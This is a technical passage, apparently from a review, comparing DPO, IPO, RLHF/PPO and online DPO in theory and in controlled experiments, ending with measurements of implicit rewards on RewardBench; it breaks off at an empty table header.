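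This is common. If labellers prefer C to A 55% of the time and only one of them judges the pair, the observed preference rate is either 0% or 100%. Even with five independent labels, all five would agree about 7% of the time.

RLHF has the same problem at the reward stage, because an explicit reward model that can fit the pair perfectly can always lower its loss by widening the gap. In practice developers stop training it, so the policy stage works with a finite gap. If the gap is 3, the optimal policy shifts the log-odds by 30 when $\beta=0.1$ and by 3 when $\beta=1$, so $\beta$ again controls the result. A DPO run stopped when its implicit reward gap reaches 3 would produce the same shifts. The methods differ in practice because RLHF can stop training the reward model early or regularise it and still optimise the policy fully, whereas DPO trains both in a single run.

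IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. In Raheja and Pochhi's form, the loss on each label is $(u-1)^2$, which penalises a lead $u$ above 1 as much as one that falls short of 1 by the same amount. If a share $p$ of labellers prefer one response, the lead that minimises the average loss over their labels is $2p-1$ for IPO and $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ for DPO.

| Share of labels for the preferred response | Best lead under DPO | Best lead under IPO |
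|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | No finite value | 1.00 |

With unanimous labels and $\beta=0.1$, IPO stops once the log-ratios differ by 10. The odds between the responses have then changed by a factor of about 22,000. Doubling $\beta$ would halve the difference in log-ratios.

IPO's target differs from the RLHF optimum even when the data are perfect, because IPO works with the preference rate itself instead of converting it to a Bradley-Terry reward. For C against A, the labellers' choices imply a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry model, but IPO's best lead is 0.1. This difference counts as an error only if one accepts that model. IPO also doesn't fix the problem with responses outside the dataset, because its loss depends on the same difference between two log-ratios as DPO's.

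### Networks that cannot represent the answer

The theorems also assume that the networks can represent the right answer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption but still assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. It judges each policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward. The results depend on which network is too limited.

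| What the networks can represent | Comparison of the resulting policies |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good, and both are optimal |
| The true reward only | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes strictly better |
| The optimal policy only | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Neither | Either can win; they tie if the reward and policy classes match |

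A restricted version of the three-response example shows why a limited policy hurts DPO more than RLHF. Suppose the policy network cannot distinguish A from B, so training can change the probability of C, but A and B keep their original odds of 5 to 3. Suppose also that C is compared with B nine times out of ten and with A otherwise.

The true reward of C is 0.2 above A's and 0.1 above B's. DPO has to fit a single gap to both, because the policy changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. The best compromise is 0.11, close to B's 0.1 because most of the labels compare C with B. The resulting policy writes C 43% of the time. In RLHF, the reward model fits all three rewards exactly, and the policy stage then weights A and B by how often the policy writes them. This gives an effective gap of 0.16, and the policy writes C 56% of the time. On the RLHF objective, the RLHF policy scores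 0.097 and the DPO policy 0.094, compared with 0.103 for an unrestricted policy.

The imbalance in the data causes nearly all of this gap. If the responses in each pair had come from the reference model, both policies would write C about 56% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can end up strictly worse than RLHF even with pairs from the reference model. Online DPO can too, even when it selects pairs with PILAF, a sampler designed to bring it closer to RLHF. PILAF draws some pairs from the current policy. For the others, it draws one response from a distribution that exaggerates the policy's changes from the reference model and the other from a distribution that partly reverses them.

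Shi and colleagues show that when the networks are adequate, PILAF gives the online DPO loss approximately the same gradient as the RLHF objective, apart from a scale factor for each prompt. The approximation is good when the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones, but it can break down when they are far off or when the true rewards vary widely. This result goes further than the resemblance between the average online DPO update and a policy gradient, because it concerns the RLHF objective itself. But matching gradients closely during training does not guarantee the best available policy when the network cannot represent the optimum.

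DPO has the advantage in the reverse example, where the reward model is the more limited network. If the reward model gives A and B the same score, RLHF leaves their odds at 5 to 3 even though B is better, while a DPO policy that can adjust all three probabilities reaches the optimum. Shi and colleagues mention InstructGPT as a case where the reward model may be the weaker network, since it was much smaller than the largest policy. But a smaller reward model isn't necessarily weaker, because judging a response may require a less complex function than writing one.

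### When labels are limited

With a finite number of labels, the question becomes how quickly each method approaches its target. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study a simple case with finitely many prompts and responses. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and response, and the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. They measure how much less true reward each policy earns than the best possible one. Apart from a cost that both methods incur for the KL penalty, the shortfall scales as

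$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and the RLHF formula omits logarithmic factors. RLHF's error depends on the complexity of the reward and DPO's on the complexity of the policy. If $\beta$ is set to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the DPO formula becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the comparison reduces to which set of features is smaller. A policy that needs four times as many features as the reward would then have about twice the error.

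The formulas probably don't show that DPO improves faster than RLHF as data accumulate, even though DPO's error bound falls in proportion to $1/n$ and RLHF's only to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the reward and policy use the same features and no limits on the weights affect the result, the equivalence argument applies to this model, so both methods return the same policy and have the same error. The different powers of $n$ then come from how the bounds were derived and from the worst cases they allow for. The dependence on the number of features is the more useful result.

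When the reward is not a weighted sum of the available features, Nika and colleagues find that RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO also has one, but developers can reduce it by adjusting $\beta$. Shi and colleagues likewise find that DPO does better when the reward model is inadequate.

Shi and colleagues also construct a task where both networks are adequate but RLHF needs far fewer labels than DPO. The true reward has $d$ possible features, but only $k$ of them matter. With $n$ labels, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$. The error is of order $k\log d/n$ for a reward model restricted to $k$ features, and of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for one trained with standard $\ell_1$ regularisation, which penalises large weights.

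With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, and 100,000 comparisons, these expressions are about 0.1 for DPO, 0.001 for the restricted reward model and 0.03 for the regularised one. Unknown constants and further logarithmic factors make the exact ratios meaningless, but the DPO expression grows with the total number of features, whereas the two reward-model expressions depend mainly on the number that matter. Shi and colleagues explain that expressing a reward through a policy can distort the reward's structure, so a simple reward may no longer be simple in the form the learner has to fit.

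The advantage depends on reward model training favoring simple explanations. Standard RLHF imposes no limit on the number of features, but Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to find simple functions even when they could represent complicated ones. In their maze example, learning a reward only requires evidence that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while learning a policy directly from comparisons requires evidence about which way to turn at every position.

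Swamy and colleagues accept Panchenko's argument that RLHF has no information about human preferences beyond the labels, but they think it gains by searching fewer policies. If the reward stage considers only simple rewards, the final policy must be optimal for one of them. DPO considers every policy in $\Pi$, including those optimal only for very complicated rewards.

Another of their theorems makes this precise. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$ be a set of simple rewards and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}})$ the set of policies optimal for them. If the networks can represent the solutions, RLHF with rewards from $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$ returns the same policy as direct training restricted to $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}})$. DPO could therefore match RLHF if it could search only those policies, but Swamy and colleagues know of no way to impose that restriction except to learn a simple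 reward and then optimise it. They also predict that the gap disappears with unlimited data, because the labels would then determine the policy everywhere. They proposed this explanation after finding evidence against several others in their own experiments, and it would take further experiments to establish whether real reward models are simple enough for it to matter.

### Must the optimum favour the preferred response?

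Yang and colleagues propose a different condition. They hold that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives every preferred response a higher probability than its rejected counterpart. In terms of the reference model, this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

for every pair in the dataset. When the condition fails, they argue, DPO only improves the policy relative to the reference model and can settle on one that still favours the rejected response.

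It is easy to construct a pair that violates the condition. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferred response's reward is 0.2 higher than the rejected one's, and the reference model's log-ratio between them is −3, which makes the preferred response about a twentieth as likely as the rejected one. The right side of the inequality is −2, so the condition fails. The RLHF optimum adds $0.2/0.1=2$ to the reference log-ratio, giving −1, so the optimal policy still produces the rejected response 2.7 times as often as the preferred one.

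With unlimited labels, about 55% of which favour the preferred response, DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 0.2, as with C and A, which have the same reward gap. The log-ratio therefore has to rise by 2, from −3 to −1, which still favours the rejected response. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum here, although the condition implies that they should differ. Favouring the rejected response is a limitation, but it comes from the RLHF objective, which trades reward against distance from the reference model, and DPO shares it.

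The error is in the half of the proof meant to show that a violation makes the two methods reach different policies. Yang and colleagues start at the RLHF optimum and make the preferred response slightly more likely. They calculate that the DPO loss falls, and conclude that the RLHF optimum cannot minimise it. But their calculation includes only labels that favour the preferred response. Moving the log-ratio from −1 to 0 reduces the loss on those labels from 0.598 to 0.554, but raises it on the other 45% of labels from 0.798 to 0.854. The overall average rises from 0.6882 to 0.6894, as it should when a policy moves away from the minimum.

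The calculation also doesn't depend on the condition being violated. With a reference log-ratio of 0, the condition holds and the RLHF optimum is at 2, yet the same one-sided calculation would show that raising the log-ratio past 2 still reduces the loss. The argument would therefore refute the equivalence even where Yang and colleagues say it holds. Their appendix is also inconsistent. One passage puts DPO's optimum at infinity, while a formula in another puts it exactly at RLHF's optimum.

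Part of the claim holds when the labels are finite and one-sided. If the dataset contains the pair once, with the expected label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio rises from −3 through −1 and past 0, so DPO's limit is not −1. But Azar and colleagues had already identified this problem, and it arises whether or not the reference model favours the rejected response. The comparison is also uneven, because it gives RLHF the true reward and DPO a single label. If a reward model were trained on that label, the gap between its rewards for the two responses would also keep growing, and the RLHF policy optimised for it would also pass 0.

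Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's updates weaken before the policy can overcome a bad reference model. Whether this happens depends on how bad the reference model is. For the pair whose log-ratio starts at −3, the weight on the update is 0.50 when training begins and still 0.43 when the log-ratio reaches 0. For a pair that starts at −47, the weight would fall to about 0.009 by the time the log-ratio reached 0, so training is likely to stall well before then.

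Gaps that large are common. Yang and colleagues report that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard preference dataset, the reference log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 47 and 45.5% of pairs violate their condition. Much of this variation may reflect length rather than quality, since longer responses are usually less probable. If each token has a typical probability of 0.6, about 90 extra tokens lower the log-probability by 46. A model can therefore write good answers consistently and still give a long preferred response a lower probability than a short rejected one.

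Their experiments do show that a poor starting point hurts DPO. They trained reference models on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the remainder. Its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were between 15% and 17%. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), reached 24% to 28% from the same reference models. CPO adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for ranking the preferred response above the rejected one, so it optimizes a different objective and does not restore the equivalence with standard RLHF. They did not run RLHF from these reference models, but the calculation for the pair at −3 suggests that it would have had the same problem.

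### What DPO optimises in each regime

The DPO loss always measures how well the implicit rewards predict the labels. The policy objective this corresponds to depends on the data and the network.

| Regime | What minimises the DPO loss | What decides the RLHF result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative labels on all pairs, adequate networks | The RLHF optimum for the true reward | The true reward and the KL penalty |
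| Some responses never compared | Any policy with the right odds among the compared responses | The reward model's guesses about the others, limited by the KL penalty |
| Unanimous or single labels on a pair | No policy, since a larger lead always helps | The reward gap when reward training stops, divided by $\beta$ |
| Policy network too limited | The closest fit to the labels, weighted by how often the data compare each pair | The best available policy for the true reward, if the reward model can represent it |
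| Few labels, with a simple true reward | The best fit among all representable policies | The best fit among policies optimal for simple rewards, if the reward model finds them |

A typical preference dataset fits several of these rows. It has two responses per prompt and one label per pair, and the policy's weights affect millions of responses that nobody has compared. With only one label for each pair, a network flexible enough to fit every label could keep lowering the loss without ever reaching a minimum. The learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the way the network generalises determine which policy training produces. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO performed significantly better at a relatively low learning rate, and trained for a single pass at $3\times10^{-7}$.

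## Controlled comparisons of DPO, PPO and online DPO

The theorems on when DPO and RLHF agree assume exact optimisation, which real training never achieves, so it takes experiments to find out which method gives better models. Most experiments train one model with offline DPO and another with PPO on the same comparisons. If PPO does better, the cause could be its loss, its on-policy data or its explicit reward model, because offline DPO differs from it in all three. Some designs change fewer things at once:

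| Comparison | Loss | On-policy data | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO and PPO | Differs | PPO only | PPO only |
| Offline DPO and online DPO with labels from a reward model | Same | Online DPO only | Online DPO only |
| Online DPO and PPO with the same reward model | Differs | Both | Both |
| Two PPO runs with different reward models | Same | Both | Differs |

### The experiments in the DPO paper

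Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward and labelled the training pairs, so the researchers could measure both parts of the RLHF objective, the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, they varied how tightly each method held the policy to the reference model, using four KL targets for PPO and four values of $\beta$, from 0.05 to 5, for DPO. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

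DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier as its reward, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain PPO's lower scores. Since both methods had the same objective, the PPO runs must not have reached the optimum. The result shows that DPO optimised better than those PPO implementations on a small model and an easy task, but it does not show how a better-tuned PPO would have done.

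The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. At high temperatures, where sampling is more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's was more stable. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO 26%.

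In direct comparisons of the two models' Reddit summaries, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 64%, if the responses were independent. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness but 47% when it did not, so the winner depended on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the conciseness prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones.

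The dialogue experiment had no useful PPO baseline. The researchers tested a PPO-trained model that others had published but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO. In this method, a model writes 128 responses and a reward model picks the best. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling or better. The experiment therefore compares DPO with selection by a reward model and gives no direct evidence about PPO training.

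### What tuning does to PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found the opposite ranking after tuning PPO. They normalised the advantages within each batch to keep their scale steady, and used batches larger than their baseline's 64 responses. They also moved the reference model slowly towards the policy by making its weights a moving average of the policy's.

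The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time. The dialogue column gives the average score that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters received from a reward model not used in training. The programming column gives the share of introductory problems that Code Llama with 34 billion parameters solved within five attempts.

| Training | Dialogue score | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
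| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On programming, PPO did much worse than DPO with the baseline settings but better after tuning. On dialogue, PPO was ahead even before tuning, so poor settings cannot account for every difference between studies. The moving reference model also changes what PPO optimises, because the derivation of DPO assumes a fixed one.

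Iterative DPO is a coarse form of online DPO that works in rounds. An explicit reward model labels the new responses, and each further round starts from the latest model and uses it as the reference. Offline DPO scored 0.611 on dialogue. Adding on-policy data and a reward model, while keeping the same loss, closed about 60% of the gap to PPO. PPO's loss, its fresher samples or its moving reference model could explain the rest. GPT-4 preferred PPO to offline DPO in 42% of comparisons and offline DPO to PPO in 30%. It preferred PPO to iterative DPO in 36% and iterative DPO to PPO in 28%.

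Xu and colleagues also tested how much DPO's results depend on how well the starting model matches the data. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, then trained it on pairs of responses labelled for safety and helpfulness. A separate model scored helpfulness relative to an already released model, so a negative score means less helpful than the released model.

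| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Offline DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Offline DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the safety rate by 16 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the model matching the preference data more closely, but the fine-tuning also directly teaches the model to give safe answers. Iterative DPO then matched PPO on safety, but its responses were far less helpful.

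DPO's low helpfulness in their final benchmark partly reflects the choice of training pairs. When both responses in a pair were safe, the label marked the more helpful one; otherwise it marked the safer one. Removing only the pairs with two unsafe responses produced a DPO model that scored 2.46 on helpfulness, with a safety rate of 80.8%. The benchmark instead used a DPO model whose training data also lacked the pairs with two safe responses, the only pairs labelled for helpfulness. That model was safer, at 95.8%, but scored −2.86 on helpfulness. PPO beat both DPO models on both measures, but the benchmark exaggerates its lead in helpfulness.

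A toy version with eight prompts and eight responses was small enough for the researchers to inspect the whole policy. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the comparisons did not cover it, which is the coverage problem from the theory. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

### Programs that tests can check

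On programming tasks, the methods can be compared without a learned reward model, because running a program against test cases shows whether it works. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues gave PPO a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For iterative DPO, they had the starting model write five programs per problem and used the same tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. The table shows the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

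| Code Llama size | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size but improved on the starting model only at the two larger sizes. On competition problems, the hardest group, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 9.1% after PPO, 3.7% after iterative DPO and 3.9% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Both methods received nearly perfect feedback, so a bad reward model cannot explain DPO's failure to improve.

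The design still doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. For many problems the starting model wrote no correct program, so the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Some of the DPO data were therefore off-policy, while PPO learned only from programs its own policy had written.

CodeContests is a harder set of competition problems. After one pass of training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the offline DPO model solved no problems and often wrote meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO solved 3.2% of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. The evaluation sampled 1,000 programs per problem from each model, checked them against the public test cases and submitted ten for the hidden ones.

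Code Llama dates from 2023, and these solve rates are far below what current models achieve. Swamy and colleagues note that developers still use on-policy reinforcement learning to train more recent reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. That choice fits the programming results, but it is not a controlled comparison.

### The choice of dataset and reward model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the data. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 already trained to follow instructions. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, using the same comparisons to train the DPO model and PPO's reward model. They evaluated the models on 11 benchmarks.

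PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean difference of 0.7. The choice of data mattered much more. DPO models trained on 14 different datasets had average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the starting model.

The average also hides large differences between skills:

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | 2.9 |
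| Safety | 2.3 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's safety lead comes from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models' responses. Training on it lowered the model's safety score with both methods, to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, DPO scored an average of 0.2 points higher on safety. Most of PPO's reasoning lead also comes from one dataset, Nectar. Its coding lead is more consistent, appearing on all five datasets.

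Ivison and colleagues observed that the PPO models were much more likely than the DPO models to write out intermediate steps on reasoning or mathematics problems, even when the prompt contained no example of this. They suggest that this habit may explain the gain in reasoning. PPO and offline DPO differ in their loss, their use of on-policy data and their use of a reward model, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the habit.

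Another of their experiments does isolate the reward model, since every run used PPO. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, with the same training data, raised the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. A reward model that does better on a benchmark for reward models doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its score on one such benchmark, RewardBench, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

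### Keeping the DPO loss and changing the data

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described online DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, using an AI system instead of human labellers. Swamy and colleagues used online DPO in a controlled test of why online methods do better.

The experiments used Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts. The offline DPO policy and an explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained on the same roughly 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected responses. Online DPO used the same loss and all the same settings as offline DPO. To save computation, the policy generated all the summaries before training instead of sampling new ones as it changed.

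GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives average win rates over three training seeds.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
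| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When online DPO started from the supervised model, it took the same number of gradient steps as offline DPO, but its win rate was about 6 percentage points higher at both model sizes. For the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO used no new human labels and gave a much larger gain than a second pass over the human comparisons.

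A win rate on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from the choice of posts alone, so the 6-point gap is more reliable than the small difference between the two online versions of the larger model. To check that the gains from online training were not specific to GPT-4o as the judge, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on an objective that combines fit to the human labels with closeness to the reference model. Online DPO again did better.

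In another experiment, they trained both methods on progressively smaller fractions of the comparisons, and the gap stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 points. That is wider than the gap in the table, so the size of the gap is less certain than which method performs better.

Because the loss never changed, these results show that PPO's loss is not necessary for an advantage over offline DPO. The advantage could come from the on-policy data, the reward model or both. Online DPO also trained on the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 25, which made the score gap as wide as possible, whereas many of the human comparisons were between summaries of similar quality.

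### Competing explanations for the gap

One of the six explanations Swamy and colleagues considered is that feedback on the policy's own responses is intrinsically more useful. They attribute it to Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), who reached it in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* after ruling out other explanations. Swamy and colleagues reply that sampling adds no information about human preferences beyond the labels. They also point out that, given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling. Neither point rules out a practical benefit from training on the policy's own responses.

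Another explanation, which also underlies the coverage theorem, is that offline DPO cannot keep the policy close to the reference model outside the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it is the whole cause, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap and some successful methods use no reference model. They add that their online and offline runs had the same regulariser. That last point is weak, because the DPO loss restrains log-ratios only for responses in its training data, and in online runs those are responses that the policy is likely to write.

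Online training might also make optimisation easier. Extra responses labelled by the reward model could help the model learn a solution more quickly, even when the original data already determine that solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. Its win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one, so redundant data of this kind made almost no difference.

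Another possible explanation for the gap is that reward models learn better than policies from data written by many different models. Swamy and colleagues tested this by having the supervised model write all the training pairs and GPT-4o label them. If varied data caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk. The results for the smaller model were as follows.

| Training on the narrower data | Win rate |
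|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 56.8% |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 58.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 65.2% |

The researchers emphasise the last row, where online training still brought a large gain. The other two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the reward model. In both, the supervised model wrote the responses and training used the DPO loss. GPT-4o labelled the pairs directly for offline DPO, while a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels ranked them for online DPO. The two results differ by only 2 points, compared with 6.4 in the main experiment, where the human comparisons covered summaries from many other models.

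This suggests that much of the original gap was due to the source of the responses, which fits the explanations based on on-policy data and coverage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the labeller also changed from people to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also the judge, which may have helped offline DPO most, since it learned from GPT-4o's labels.

The remaining rival explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses than a policy's implicit reward does. Swamy and colleagues found evidence for this, but they also found that the explicit models were already better on familiar data. They wanted to know why two networks with the same starting point and labels would differ.

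### Why judging may be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a response can be a simpler function to learn than producing one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes a few simple rules, but filling one in takes a search. Computer scientists suspect that many problems have this property. When comparisons are limited, such a gap would favour online training, which in effect searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

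This may seem to contradict the derivation of DPO, in which every reward corresponds to a policy and the policy can stand in for the reward. Swamy and colleagues reply that two functions can determine each other and still differ in complexity. They build on the token-level reading of DPO, in which the policy's logits are a Q-function. With $\beta = 1$ and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty,

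$$Q^*(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\,\text{starting with}\,(s,a)}e^{r(x,y)}$$

where the sum runs over every finished response that begins with the text $s$ followed by the token $a$. Suppose a response has two tokens. Starting with token $X$ leads to finished responses with rewards of 2 and 0, and starting with token $Y$ leads to rewards of 1 and 1. The Q-values are $\log(e^2+1)=2.13$ and $\log(2e)=1.69$, so the policy should start with $X$ about 61% of the time.

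A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy has to choose its first token based on everything that could follow, which for a summary of up to 53 tokens is an enormous number of continuations. DPO has to learn the policy, the harder function, from the comparisons.

To support their claim that summarization has a generation-verification gap, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model in best-of-25 sampling. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries almost as well as one as large as the policy. A larger reward model did not help a smaller policy, but a larger policy wrote better summaries. These results fit the idea that judging needs less capacity than writing, but they would also occur if the number or accuracy of the human labels, rather than network size, limited every reward model.

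For a more direct test, they looked for tasks where online DPO should lose its advantage. In one, the model had to summarise each post in two words, with a limit of five tokens. With so few tokens to generate, writing a good summary should be about as easy as recognising one. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to only 23.2%. For full-length summaries from a model of the same size, the same extra round had added almost 10 points.

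The result matches the prediction, but better coverage would also explain it. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of the two-word summaries the policy might write. An experiment that shortened the responses while keeping coverage equally poor would distinguish between the two explanations.

The other task made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. The models never saw the reference for a new post, so predicting a summary's score required knowing roughly what was in the reference, and a model that knew that could write a similar summary itself. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further round of online DPO scored 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

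Coverage is a less convincing explanation for this result, because the supervised model had also written all the training pairs in the GPT-4o experiment, where online training still gave a large gain. But a reward model that cannot predict its target gives poor labels whether or not the policy is equally hard to learn. The experiment shows that online DPO needs a learnable reward, which is one part of the hypothesis.

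Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. They predict a wider gap between online and offline training on tasks that require longer planning, such as conversations with many turns or work by software agents, but their experiments covered only single summaries.

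## Measurements of the implicit reward as a reward model

The DPO derivation gives every language model an implicit reward, but it doesn't guarantee that this reward ranks new responses well. Researchers test this on labelled comparisons that were not in the training data. For each response, they calculate the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model, and they count a pair as correct if the preferred response has the higher log-ratio. The accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and random guessing gives 50%. $\beta$ scales both log-ratios equally and the partition function cancels, so neither affects the result.

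Suppose the trained model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the reference model gives it −125, so its log-ratio is 5. For the rejected response, the log-probabilities are −80 and −82, so its log-ratio is 2. The pair counts as correct because 5 is greater than 2, although the trained model is $e^{40}$ times as likely to write the rejected response, perhaps because it is shorter.

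### Released models on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated more than 80 released models, including chat models trained with DPO and explicit reward models. In older test sets, labellers disagreed so often that accuracy could not go much above 60–70%. *RewardBench* therefore collected pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the rejected program, and included the older sets at half weight.

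The best explicit reward model scored 89.0 overall, and the best DPO model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, scored 77.4. The table compares two models built on Mistral 7B.

| Test | Zephyr-7B-alpha (DPO) | RM-Mistral-7B (explicit) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Harder chat, with trick questions | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Safety | 74.3 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Older preference test sets | 53.5 | 75.3 |
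| Overall | 73.4 | 79.3 |

The largest gap between DPO models and explicit reward models is on the older test sets, where DPO models generally did little better than guessing. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 scored 52.8 on them, and three Qwen 1.5 chat models scored between 41 and 43. Some explicit models had an advantage because they had trained on the training portions of the same datasets, but Starling-RM-34B had not and still scored 71.4. Some DPO models did better than explicit ones on the harder chat questions. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2 on these and Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2, although Starling scored much higher overall.

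These comparisons cannot show that DPO caused the differences, because the developers used different data. Zephyr-7B-beta differs from the alpha version only in how its developers filtered the same preference dataset, yet it scored 13 points lower on safety, at 61.0.

Explicit models were still ahead in a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models generalise across diverse preferences. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55.4. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit model from the same Llama family, scored 64.7, and a later Skywork model scored 70.0. Here too, the models were trained on different data.

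### Training both kinds of reward on the same data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, removed this difference. They trained one explicit reward model and one DPO model for each combination of three language models and three preference datasets. They tested both on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three training datasets.

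| Starting model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
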